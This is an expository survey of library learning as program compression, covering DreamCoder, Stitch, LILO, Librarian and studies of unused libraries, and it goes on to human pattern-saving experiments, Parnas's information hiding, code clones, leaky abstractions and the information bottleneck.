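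Refactoring mattered because programs can share a structure without sharing much text. One of DreamCoder's programs doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted 1 from every number. Both were recursive and written in very basic operations, with few useful parts in common. But both can be rewritten as programs that apply some operation to every item of a list. DreamCoder extracted this shared structure as a function, which programmers call "map", with the operation as an argument. It searched about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings of each program. Ellis and colleagues stored these in a graph of about a million nodes, which took minutes to compute, whereas listing the rewritings one by one would have taken centuries.

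In the third phase, DreamCoder trained the neural network on tasks it had solved and on "fantasies". To make a fantasy, it assembled a random program from library functions, ran it, and used the output as a new task, with the program as the solution. This gave the network far more training data than the original tasks could.

A larger library makes solutions shorter but also gives the search more options at every step. If each node of a program can be any of 20 operations or values, there are about 26 billion ways to fill 8 nodes. Adding a function that shortens the solution from 8 nodes to 4 raises the number of options per node to 21 but reduces the number of combinations to about 194,000. If the new function doesn't help with the task, the solution still has 8 nodes and the number of combinations rises to about 38 billion. Every function in the library therefore enlarges the search for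 tasks that don't use it, much as a larger dictionary makes all references longer. DreamCoder's neural network reduced this effect by ranking unlikely options low.

DreamCoder built new functions from ones it had already learned. After six cycles, it could sort a list by repeatedly calling a learned function for the nth largest number, which in turn called learned functions for finding a maximum and filtering a list. It found this program in less than 10 minutes. The same program has 32 function calls when written in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it in that form by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

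### Stitch: building a function from the top down

Refactoring every program in every possible way took a lot of computation. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, which builds candidate functions directly and checks them against the programs. A function's utility is the size of the programs before rewriting, minus their size afterwards, minus the size of the function itself. This is the calculation from the shop example, except that Stitch gives different kinds of node different weights.

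Stitch starts with a hole, which any expression can fill, and fills it in step by step. On the shop's programs, one early candidate is (round ??), where ?? marks the hole. It matches one expression in each program, and these expressions have 6, 8 and 8 nodes. Filling in the hole never adds matches, and a call can't save more nodes than the expression it replaces contains, so no function built from (round ??) can save more than 22 nodes. Another candidate, (× 3 ??), matches only one expression, (× 3 x), which has 3 nodes, so functions built from it can save at most 3. Once Stitch has found f, which saves 5, it can drop (× 3 ??) without checking any of the functions that could be built from it.

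Two further rules remove candidates that are more general than the programs require. If an argument has the same value in every match, Stitch puts the value into the function's body. This rules out g, the function with the tax rate as an argument, if every program uses 1.2. If two arguments are always equal, Stitch merges them. Bowers and colleagues tested Stitch on eight collections of programs for drawing objects or building towers from blocks. Without any such shortcuts, it ran out of time or memory on all eight. With only the rule about constant arguments turned off, Stitch exhausted 50 gigabytes of memory on five of them.

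Stitch finds the best single function, apart from a rare exception caused by the constant-argument rule. This exception never affected the choice in preliminary tests. To build a library, Stitch adds the function, rewrites all the programs and searches again. Choosing the best function at each step may not produce the best library overall.

Stitch took tens of milliseconds to find a function in programs from DreamCoder's experiments. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used less than a hundredth of the memory, although DreamCoder ran on eight processors and Stitch on one. Stitch's libraries compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's in four of the five domains, and usually did in the fifth, list processing.

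The eight larger collections had 250 programs each, with average lengths from 76 to 189 symbols. Stitch learned up to 10 functions from 80% of each collection, with average running times from a quarter of a second to 77 seconds, depending on the collection. The functions made the remaining programs 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter, not counting the library itself. DreamCoder found no functions in any of these collections, despite hours of running time and 256 gigabytes of memory.

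Stitch gained this speed by comparing only the written form of programs. It misses the doubling function shared by (× 2 8) and (× 7 2), because the 2 is in a different place. It also misses some functions that take other functions as arguments, which explains its weaker results on lists. Bowers and colleagues therefore used one round of DreamCoder's refactoring to expose shared structure, then searched it with Stitch's method. This combination found all five list functions they were looking for, including "map", in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder needed more than two and a half days.

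### LILO: names for the functions

Stitch gives each function it extracts a label such as fn_42. This is enough for a search program, but a language model uses names to infer what code does. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combined Stitch with language models. One model wrote programs from a description of each task, alongside an enumerative search like DreamCoder's. Another wrote a name and a short explanation for each new function, based on examples of its use. LILO also counted definitions when choosing functions, minimising the size of the definition plus the size of the rewritten programs.

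In the text-editing tasks, for example, Stitch extracted an expression that matched a, e, i, o or u. The language model named it vowel_regex. A library function for replacing consonants could then define a consonant as "not vowel_regex".

The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The DreamCoder in this comparison is a later version that also used the task descriptions.

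| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and enumerative search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model, unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (named functions and enumerative search) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

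The language model performed worse with unnamed functions in all three domains. Adding names reversed part of this decline in two of them but didn't help with drawing, where some of the explanations were vague or wrong. According to one explanation, a line doubled in length, but its length stayed constant. Even with names, the language model by itself did no better than it had without a library.

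LILO's large advantage over DreamCoder in text editing comes mostly from the language model, which had already learned what vowels are. LILO gained less than one percentage point in two domains over the same model and enumerative search without a library. It gained 11 points in drawing, but the size of this gain is uncertain because LILO's results there varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points).

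A second test gives better evidence that the libraries themselves help. Grand and colleagues froze each final library and used it in an enumerative search with no language model. The search solved 22% of the text-editing tasks with the basic language alone and 64% with LILO's library. On the drawing tasks, it solved 1% and 41%. A library can be very useful to a search program that must otherwise build everything from basic operations, but add little for a language model that has seen similar code in training.

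### Librarian and MiniCode

These systems worked with small programs in specialised languages. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied library learning to ordinary Python. It introduced a method, Librarian, and a benchmark, MiniCode, which tests whether coding agents can move the shared parts of several programs into one library.

Librarian starts by having a language model describe each program, then groups programs with similar descriptions. It takes three programs from a group at a time and looks for existing library functions that might help. The language model proposes eight ways to rewrite the three programs, with new functions if needed. Librarian rejects any proposal that makes a program pass fewer tests than before. Among the rest, it keeps the one with the smallest value of

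L(library) + sum over all programs of L(program | library).

This is a two-part code that includes the cost of the definitions. Each length is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p comes from a second language model. A plain token count would reward cryptic code, like the entries in contests to write the shortest Perl program. Conventional code is more probable under a language model and takes fewer bits per token, so a longer but more natural program can have the shorter description. In a small comparison of 19 pairs of rewrites, this measure agreed with human preferences better than the alternatives. The four judges had written the paper, though they did not know the scores.

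MiniCode contains human-written solutions to programming competition problems and software projects that language models wrote as variations on a common idea. The small projects have about 200 lines each and the large ones about 6,400. Each program keeps its original tests. The table shows results on the competition programs. A description length below 1 means that the library and rewritten programs together are shorter than the originals. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

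| System | Description length | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian, with o4-mini | 0.53 | 90.7% |
| Codex, with o4-mini | 0.83 | 74.2% |
| Claude Code, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.07 | 82.5% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 84.4% |

Librarian and Codex used the same language model, so Librarian's method of proposing several rewrites and choosing among them by test results and description length seems to matter. On the software projects, agents made the code longer in every collection for which the paper gives results. The large projects grew by 20% to 80%, and the small ones became 1.9 to 9.1 times as long. Sometimes an agent wrote a library, imported it and then wrote the same code again instead of calling it. Kovačič and colleagues did not run Librarian's full procedure on these projects, so it has been shown to work only on short programs. All these models date from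 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to agents of late 2026.

Librarian's libraries averaged about 10 functions, with about five calls per function, but 38% of the functions were used only once in their collection. By the node count from the shop example, a function with a single use always makes the total longer. Librarian can still keep one because it compares complete rewrites, and a rewrite with one very useful function may also contain a useless one. Kovačič and colleagues warn that compression may not be correlated with reuse, and they describe measuring and encouraging reuse in large projects as an open problem. Still, when they added their selection method to an earlier system, REGAL, the share of new drawing problems it solved rose from 49% to 70%, and the share of new date problems rose from 90% to 95%.

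### Libraries that go unused

A system that builds a library may solve more problems for reasons other than the library. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) counted how often two language-model systems reused what they had saved, to check whether the libraries explained the systems' reported gains in mathematical accuracy.

LEGO-Prover wrote formal proofs and saved lemmas, small proven statements that could help with later theorems. It produced more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its successful proofs. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that only one of these appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more. The system might have reworded a lemma while keeping its name, so they also searched for lemma names and found six that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in three.

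The other system, TroVE, solved word problems by writing Python programs. It made 15 attempts at each problem and chose the most common answer. Five attempts did not use the library, five created a new function and five used a function from the library. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 test questions, the final libraries contained 15 functions. Only two contributed to later correct solutions, a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once.

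Saved work could also help indirectly, for example if an old lemma served as a model for a new one. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues removed the sharing between problems and kept the rest of each system. LEGO-Prover then solved only one problem fewer, though this test covered just 12 problems and two runs. For TroVE, they replaced the five library attempts with other kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, significantly in two, and fell slightly in geometry. They attribute most of the original improvements to repeated attempts, with LEGO-Prover correcting its failed proofs and TroVE taking a majority vote.

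*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, calls for comparing systems with and without a library using the same amount of computation. Otherwise, when a system uses extra computation to build a library, researchers might credit the library for an improvement that came from the extra attempts.

Language models may still be able to learn a useful library, despite these results. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the word problems were too varied and that Python's standard libraries already covered most of what the problems had in common, which would have left few functions worth storing. Librarian had better conditions for reuse because it grouped similar programs before looking for functions, whereas TroVE took problems one at a time and had to save functions before later problems were available.

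Hernandez Cano and colleagues propose choosing functions by their expected utility over future programs as well as past ones, because a function that shortens past programs may never be needed again, and one that appeared only once may be useful many times later. They tested whether people choose this way when they save parts of a pattern.

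## Patterns that people save for later use

Hernandez Cano and colleagues used a puzzle they call the Pattern Builder Task. Participants see a target pattern of filled and empty cells on a 10×10 grid and have to rebuild it on an empty canvas. They start with six basic patterns: a blank grid, a horizontal line, a vertical line, a diagonal, a triangle and the outline of a square. Three operations combine two patterns by adding them, subtracting one from the other or keeping only their overlap. Four more change a single pattern by swapping its filled and empty cells or reflecting it in one of three directions.

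Each operation is one step, and participants can build on the result of any earlier step in the same puzzle. They can also save a result as a helper, which then works like another basic pattern in every later puzzle until they delete it.

Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, give the example of a thick cross, with bars two cells wide. The basic horizontal line fills the sixth row of the grid, and four steps turn it into the cross:

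1. Reflect the line, which gives a line in the fifth row.
2. Add the two lines to make a horizontal bar.
3. Reflect the bar along the diagonal to make a vertical bar.
4. Add the two bars.

In the first experiment, the next target is this cross with a square outline added. Someone who saved the cross can finish in one step, while someone who starts again this way needs five.

### Compressing past tasks or expected ones

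Participants have to decide what to save without knowing which puzzles will follow. Under retrospective compression, a learner saves the helpers that most shorten the solutions to tasks already seen, as DreamCoder does. Under prospective compression, a learner also counts the tasks it expects. After t tasks, it picks the set of helpers H that maximises

E[CU(H, P*) | C₁, …, Cₜ].

CU is the compression utility from the previous section, P* is the set of solutions to all tasks, past and future, and C₁ to Cₜ are the targets seen so far. E is the expected value, an average over the possible futures weighted by their probability.

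Suppose the first target is an X with a vertical line added. Its program is (add (add d (reflect d)) v), where d is the diagonal and v is the vertical line. The program has 6 nodes, 4 of which make up the X. The X and the whole target have each occurred once, so their utilities are 4 and 6. A retrospective learner with room for one helper therefore saves the whole target.

Suppose the learner thinks that the next three targets will all contain the X with probability p, and that otherwise none will. It doesn't expect the whole target to return. The expected utility of the X is then 4 + 12p, which is greater than 6 if p is more than one sixth. If p is one half, a prospective learner expects a utility of 10 from the X and saves it.

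If the second target contains the X, the X's retrospective utility rises to 8, and the retrospective learner will probably save it too. In such a case, the two learners differ only in what they save after the first target.

### Two orders of tasks

Most of the 14 targets in the first experiment extend an earlier target by one or two operations. Finished targets are therefore good helpers, and a retrospective learner saves them without predicting anything, so results from this order of targets can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

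The second experiment had 16 targets in four groups of four. The targets in a group share a part h, which participants never see by itself as a target in that group. The group applies the same four transformations in the same order, where x is a basic pattern:

1. h with x added
2. h with x subtracted
3. the overlap of h and x
4. the inverse of h, with x added

If h is the X, these targets take 3, 3, 3 and 4 steps from scratch, or 13 in total. Someone who saves the X while building the first target needs 3, 1, 1 and 2 steps, or 7 in total. Saving the finished targets helps much less, because Hernandez Cano and colleagues chose the patterns so that no target in a group can be built in fewer steps from another target than from h. A learner who notices how the groups work can save the shared part the first time it appears.

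Each experiment had 30 participants, recruited online, but it is unclear how many the results are based on. According to an appendix, exclusions left 26 people in the first experiment and 25 in the second, but the number listed in the results is 30 for both. Zhao and colleagues, who appear to describe the same first experiment, recruited 34 people and kept 30.

### What people saved

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
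|---|---|---|
| Targets rebuilt correctly | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| People who saved at least one helper | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| New helpers per target | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Steps per target | 3.93 | 4.51 |
| Program length without helpers | 8.64 | 9.56 |

A search program without helpers reached its computing limit on the seventh target of the first experiment and the ninth of the second. People completed most of the later targets, and they took fewer than half as many steps as there are operations in a program built only from the basic patterns.

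Helpers account for only part of that difference. The program length counts a repeated part every time it occurs, whereas participants can refer back to an earlier step in the same puzzle. The thick cross takes four steps, but written out as one program it has six operations, because the horizontal bar appears twice. People could therefore use fewer steps than the program length without saving any helpers. Zhao and colleagues measured helper use more directly and found that the share of steps using a saved helper rose from 21% on the first target to 87% on the last.

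They also found that the time people took to build a target correlated strongly (0.82) with the number of candidates that a search program with a library considered before it found a solution. The length of the target's program did not reliably predict building time. Having the right helper may therefore save people more effort in finding a solution than in carrying it out.

To test the two hypotheses, Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared people's helpers with those of two kinds of program. The retrospective algorithm solved each target, then saved the parts of its solution with the highest compression utility over the tasks so far. It saved about as many helpers per task as people did. The other kind used a language model, GPT-5.2 with a low reasoning setting, to write Python code for each target, and the model could define helper functions. One version saw the earlier targets and the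 other did not. The researchers included the language model to show which helpers someone would choose from a general sense of which shapes are natural, without trying to compress anything.

The researchers then calculated how much each set of helpers would compress the full list of tasks, including tasks that came after the helpers were saved. As an upper bound, they used an oracle that chose helpers using the full list of tasks. In the first experiment, people and the retrospective algorithm both came close to the oracle. In the second, people again came close to the oracle and did better than the retrospective algorithm. The language-model programs did worse than people in both experiments.

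The kind of helper people created also changed with the order of the tasks. In the first experiment, among people who created helpers, the proportion who saved the finished target rose from 50.8% in the first seven puzzles to 78.5% in the last seven. In the second experiment, the four people shown as examples tended to save the shared parts. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people compress patterns with future tasks in mind.

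### Other ways to make the same choices

In the experiments, the helpers people saved suited later tasks, but this doesn't prove that people predicted those tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a learner that infers how the tasks are generated, and their formula doesn't specify the probabilities of future tasks. So they could not check whether such a learner would save the same helpers as people, or how many examples it would need.

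The comparison also favours people over the retrospective algorithm because it pools their choices. At each point, the researchers took the helpers that participants had created most often. If 12 of 30 people save the X and the other 18 each save something different, the X is the most common helper even though most people didn't save it. Pooling removes accidental choices, as the researchers intended, but it can produce a better library than a typical participant had. The paper reports the difference in compression without a significance test.

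People might also save intermediate parts just in case, since saving a helper takes one click. One of the original models similarly saved each step of its solution with a fixed probability. It failed on the last four targets of the first experiment, so Hernandez Cano and colleagues left it out of the comparison with people in both experiments. The second experiment therefore doesn't compare people with a simple strategy that saves intermediate parts without predicting anything.

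Another possibility is that people like reusable parts for their own sake. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018) studied puzzles in which people write a program to produce a series of actions. In one example, a program of 13 instructions produces 38 actions by calling stored sequences. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues also had people write programs for sequences of actions in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (2023). Participants tended to use fewer actions and shorter programs, but they reused parts even more than a preference for short programs would predict. Someone who likes reusable parts might save the X before having any reason to expect another one.

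What people have used before may also be enough to explain much of what they store. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, asked people to learn melodies, recall them and predict how they would continue. Their model looks for a program that is short and gets most of the notes right. For example, "go up three steps from D" produces D E F G, so it stores the melody D E F B with one wrong note. The model minimises

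number of wrong notes + β × program length,

where β sets how much the learner cares about saving memory. It can consider only a limited number of programs, and it is more likely to try parts it has used often. These parts also take less space to refer to. The model keeps one library for the current melody and another that carries over to later ones.

This model explained what people recalled and how they expected melodies to continue better than models that stored only repetitions or chunks, used a fixed grammar or had a single library. Zhou and colleagues did not test a model that forecasts future tasks, and they used real melodies instead of an order designed to reward prediction, so their results don't rule out prospective compression. But a learner of this kind could keep a part after using it once and have it ready when it returns.

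The Pattern Builder data could provide a sharper test of whether people learn to predict the groups. If they do, they should become more likely to save the shared part on the first target of each new group. Someone who saves parts in retrospect would usually wait until the second target, and someone who saves them at random would do so equally often in every group.

### Memory for sequences of two tones

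Participants in the Pattern Builder Task choose what to save by clicking on it. People also seem to compress patterns when they are only trying to remember them, as in Wu and colleagues' recall experiment with colours. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues tested this with sequences of two tones, A and B. Participants heard a sequence many times and had to notice when one of its tones changed.

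Planton and colleagues predicted that a sequence would be harder to remember if its shortest description was longer. Their language for describing sequences has two basic instructions, "stay on the same tone" and "change to the other". It also allows any part to be repeated, including one that already contains repetitions. How much a repetition adds to the description's length depends only on the number of digits in the repeat count, so AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB are equally complex. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure of complexity is computable.

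For sequences of 16 tones, the correlation between complexity and performance, a combined measure of speed and accuracy, was 0.98, though this was calculated from averages for only ten sequences. The correlation was 0.63 for 12 tones and about the same for 8. For 6 tones, complexity had no clear effect once the researchers removed the sequence AAAAAA. They suggest that people can remember six tones without compressing them.

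This measure predicted performance better than several alternatives, including one based on Lempel-Ziv compression. Lempel-Ziv rates AABBAABBAABBAABB as the least compressible of the sequences tested, because it has no instruction for repeating a pattern, but people found the sequence easy. Planton and colleagues chose the longer sequences themselves, which might have favoured their measure. But they tested every suitable sequence of 6 and 8 tones, and their measure still predicted performance better than the alternatives.

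Besides description length, surprise affected how easily people noticed a changed tone. They noticed it more easily if it created an unusual transition, such as two As in a row in a sequence that otherwise alternates. In sequences 6 tones long, surprise predicted performance but complexity did not. People were also slightly slower to notice a completely new third tone when the sequence was complex. Detecting a new tone requires no memory of the order, so part of the effect of complexity may come from divided attention.

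People did not always seem to use the shortest description either. ABBAAB has a complexity of 5 if one divides it into AB, BA and AB, pairs that each consist of a tone and a change, but this division splits BB and AA. If a description must keep identical neighbours together, the complexity rises to 9. Across all the experiments with sound, a measure with this restriction predicted performance better than the original. A sequence of 16 tones can have tens of thousands of descriptions in this language, and Planton and colleagues doubt that people could search them all. They suggest that people first group identical tones and then look for repetition among the groups, a method that can miss the shortest description.

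## Program interfaces that hide design decisions

In both retrospective and prospective compression, the value of a stored part is how much it shortens a set of programs. Programmers also want to change one part of a program without rewriting the rest, divide the writing among several people, and understand one part without reading the others. David Parnas argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that these benefits depend on where programmers divide the program.

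### Two ways to divide an index program

His example is a program that produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index, which lets a reader look up a line, such as a title, by any of its words. The program reads a list of lines, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The titles "red clay pots" and "old maps" give five entries: "clay pots red", "maps old", "old maps", "pots red clay" and "red clay pots". Parnas thought a good programmer could write this in a week or two, but he treated it as a large project whose parts, called modules, go to different people.

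The first division follows the processing steps. An input module stores the lines in memory, packing four characters into each machine word. A circular shift module makes a table of where each shift starts, an alphabetizing module sorts the table, and an output module prints the result. A fifth module runs the others in order. The modules share the stored text and the tables, so the programmers must agree on the formats before they can start.

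The second division assigns each decision that might change to a single module. A new line-storage module holds the text, and the other modules get characters from it by calling functions. For example, CHAR(r, w, c) returns character c of word w in line r. The circular shifter has a similar function for shifts, which works whether or not a list of shifts exists in memory. The alphabetizer has a function ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes ith in alphabetical order. Input, output and overall control remain separate modules.

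Suppose the lines no longer fit in memory and have to go on disk. Under the first division, the input module must write the lines to disk, and the modules that shift, sort and print them must stop using memory addresses to find them. Parnas concludes that every module has to change. Under the second division, a programmer rewrites line storage so that CHAR reads from the disk. The other modules still call CHAR with the same three numbers and get the same character. The table shows which modules must change for each of the five decisions Parnas considered.

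| Decision that changes | Division by processing steps | Division by design decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Storing an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Circular shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
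| Sorting the whole list before printing | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

Parnas chose both the divisions and the changes, so his comparison is an argument rather than an experiment. He reports that students used the second division successfully in class projects. He also considers it easier to understand, but calls this a subjective judgement.

Both divisions could produce exactly the same machine code. The length of the finished program therefore can't show which division is better.

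### Interfaces and abstract data types

A program part's interface is what its users can rely on, as distinct from how the part works inside. For example, users of CHAR can rely on getting the right character without knowing how line storage packs it. Under the principle Parnas called information hiding, each module hides a design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

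Parnas found a mistake in his own second design. The circular shifter's interface specified that all shifts of the first line came before those of the second. The other modules needed only a list containing every shift once and a way to find each shift's original line. Specifying the order ruled out a version that produces the shifts in alphabetical order, which would make a separate alphabetizing step unnecessary.

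Barbara Liskov and Stephen Zilles applied similar ideas to data in 1974. An abstract data type is a set of objects with a set of operations, and, as Liskov explains in *The Power of Abstraction*, the operations are the only way to use the objects. *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy* (Liskov, 1987) gives the example of a set of integers with operations to insert a number and to test whether a number is present. The program might keep the numbers in a sorted list or in order of arrival, and users of the set need not know which.

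### A function with one use

In Parnas's second design, the alphabetizer has a function, ALPH, that prepares the alphabetical order. The program calls ALPH only once, before it first uses ITH, so defining it as a function saves no symbols. If a programmer later decides to search for each entry only when the output module needs it, ALPH may have nothing left to do, and its definition and call would then only add to the symbol count. But having ALPH and ITH allows the programmer to make this change without editing the output module.

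Hiding decisions can also make a program slower, because the modules call each other's functions so often. Parnas proposed a tool that would insert a function's code wherever a program calls it, so that programmers could keep the division into modules without the calls slowing the program. Modern compilers often do this.

### Passages that match by coincidence

Programmers can also merge code that they should have kept separate. The online shop from the section on extracted functions had three price programs that shared the function f(a) = (round (+ 5 (× 1.2 a))), which adds 20% tax and a delivery charge of 5. Suppose the shop now estimates a parcel's weight in grams with the program (round (+ 5 (× 1.2 w))), which adds 20% for padding and 5 grams for a label, then rounds. Stitch, which compares only the written form of programs, would treat this as a fourth use of f.

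Then the tax rises to 25%. Changing the rate in f would also change the weight of every parcel, so a programmer adds an argument k, which is true for prices, and replaces 1.2 with (if k 1.25 1.2). When the delivery charge rises to 6, f needs another condition. The table gives the total number of nodes in the four programs and any function they share.

| | No shared function | f for prices and weight | f for prices only |
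|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 21 | 25 |
| After the tax rise | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| After the delivery rise | 30 | 31 | 25 |

Merging all four programs gives the shortest code at first but the longest after two changes. Passing the rate and the charge as arguments would take 29 nodes at the end, but each price program would contain its own copy of the tax rate.

Sandi Metz's *The Wrong Abstraction* describes a common pattern. One programmer moves duplicated code into a shared function. Another finds that the function almost fits a new requirement and adds a parameter and a condition, and others do the same until the code is incomprehensible. People are reluctant to discard it because it looks like it took so much work. Metz recommends copying the shared code back into every place that uses it, deleting what each place doesn't need, and then looking again for what they have in common. Her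 slogan is "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction". Joel Drapper points out that she objects to keeping an abstraction that no longer fits, not to creating abstractions.

Jason Swett, in *Why I don't buy "duplication is cheaper than the wrong abstraction"*, agrees with this remedy but thinks duplication usually does more harm than the wrong abstraction. He thinks the worst case is a copy that nobody knows about, because a programmer can change one copy and leave the other inconsistent.

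### How often copies cause faults

In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2017) searched five software systems, four of them commercial, for passages that matched apart from names, constants and a few edits. They found 1,427 groups of copies. In 724 groups, the copies differed by more than names and constants. Developers of the systems judged the differences unintentional in 203 of these groups and confirmed faults in 107 of those. In one group, a programmer had added a check for missing data to only one of two copies. Seventeen of the faults could crash the system or lose data.

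These results also support Metz, because Juergens and colleagues counted about three quarters of the groups with differences as intentional, and a shared function would have needed an argument or a condition for many of those differences. They counted doubtful cases as intentional and harmless, so the real number of faults may be higher. They did not compare the copies with similar code that programmers had merged, so the study shows that copies lead to faults but not that merging them would have led to fewer.

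Maintainers seem to make fewer mistakes when they know about the copies. The system with the lowest rate of unintentional differences was written in Cobol, and its maintainers routinely searched for copies before changing anything. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016), a case study of three Java systems, found faults in 17% of inexact copies. Developers had changed most of these copies together, which suggests that they knew about them.

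AI coding agents can add copies much faster than people can check them. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five programming tasks in existing Python projects, where later tasks built on the agents' earlier code. After the first task, 13.8% of the series contained a function that the agent had rewritten instead of calling. By the fifth, 50.8% did, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The agents had looked at nearly all of their own relevant functions, but the share they called fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. Ma and colleagues counted a function as rewritten if the new code called at least 80% of the functions that the original called, but not the original itself. This measure doesn't show whether an agent had a good reason to keep the two functions separate.

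Human reviewers may not correct the problem. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents proposed software changes with more redundant code than people did, but that reviewers responded less negatively to the agents' changes.

### Refusing to merge identical instructions

SkillZip, the method for shortening AI agents' instruction files, has a safeguard against merging instructions that match only by coincidence. For each instruction, Bai and colleagues record a guard, which is the condition under which the instruction applies. SkillZip may leave two identical-looking instructions separate if their guards are incompatible, even if merging them would shorten the file. It checks compatibility before calculating how much length a merge would save.

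If instructions are compatible but differ slightly, SkillZip can store a common rule with exceptions. In one illustration, 94 tokens of repeated steps become 52: 32 for the definition, 17 for references and 3 for exceptions. In tests with three language models on three benchmarks, SkillZip shortened the files by 31.2% on average. The average score was 0.577, compared with 0.570 for the full files, but scores fell in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

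This safeguard works only if the conditions are in the text. The expression (round (+ 5 (× 1.2 w))) doesn't show that 1.2 stands for padding rather than tax, so a program that reads only the code has no basis for keeping the weight separate. Naming the two numbers "tax_rate" and "padding" would provide that basis.

### Leaky abstractions

A good division can still hide something its users need. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), Joel Spolsky claims that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." One of his examples is TCP, which provides reliable connections over an unreliable network. On an overloaded network, TCP still works but becomes very slow. He also notes that reading a large table row by row or column by column gives the same values, but one order can take far longer because of how the computer manages its memory.

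Parnas's line storage could leak in the same way. If CHAR reads from a disk, the alphabetizer still gets the right characters but may have to wait for them. To make the alphabetizer faster, its author might have to learn how line storage arranges lines on the disk. Willison (2002), in *Leaky abstractions*, quotes Spolsky's conclusion that abstractions "save us time working, but they don’t save us time learning".

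*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a reply to Spolsky, argues that an abstraction is like a specification and cannot fail. When one seems to fail, either the implementation doesn't meet the specification or someone chose the wrong abstraction for the purpose. On this view, if users need fast access, CHAR's interface should guarantee it. That would protect them from a slow disk, but it might also rule out moving the lines to disk, which the interface was supposed to allow.

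### What a description length can include

A description length can include future changes if someone can list them and estimate their probabilities. One would then minimise

L(program) + sum over possible changes c of p(c) · L(edit for c | program),

where p(c) is the probability of the change and the last term is the length of the edit it requires. In the shop, the fully merged version has 21 nodes, and a tax rise adds 7. The version that keeps the weight separate has 25 nodes, and a tax rise replaces 1. If a tax rise has probability p, the expected totals are 21 + 7p and 25 + p, so keeping the weight separate is better when p is greater than two thirds.

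The same approach favours Parnas's second division. If each of his five changes happens once, programmers have to change modules 16 times under the first division and 5 times under the second. Parnas told designers to begin with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change. Neither his method nor this approach helps with a change that nobody expected.

A contract, the set of promises in an interface, also determines who is responsible when something goes wrong. Two circular shifters could have identical code that lists the shifts in line order, while only one promises this order in its interface. If an author changes the order and another module stops working, the author is at fault if the interface promised the order; otherwise, the fault lies with whoever relied on it. The number of symbols in the promise doesn't determine who has to fix the program.

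A contract also defines which behaviour is wrong. If CHAR returns the wrong character for the last word of every line, a lossless description of the program has to reproduce that error, but under the contract it is a fault that the author of the line storage module should fix.

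## Human categories and word meanings

Words leave out details too. Someone who hears that a bird is on the roof can expect feathers and wings, but doesn't learn its species or size. The word "bird" covers thousands of species, so it is a lossy code. A language with more words would lose less, but its speakers would have more distinctions to make. The information bottleneck (IB), which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, expresses this trade-off as a quantity to minimise.

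### The information bottleneck

A speaker has an exact meaning M in mind and says a word W. The listener wants to know something about the world, U. The best way of choosing words minimises

I(M;W) − β · I(W;U).

The first term, complexity, is the mutual information between meaning and word, or the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's exact meaning. The second, accuracy, is the number of bits the word carries about what matters to the listener. β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. When β is 1 or less, no vocabulary does better than using one word for everything, because a word chosen from M alone can't carry more information about U than about M.

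Suppose an orchard grows equal numbers of four kinds of apple. Sweet apples make up 90% of kind A, 60% of B, 40% of C and 10% of D. The speaker knows an apple's kind and can call it "dax" or "wug", and the listener wants to know whether it is sweet. The table shows the best use of the two words as β rises.

| β | "Dax" for A | "Dax" for B | "Dax" for C | "Dax" for D | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
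|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 92% | 65% | 35% | 8% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.19 |

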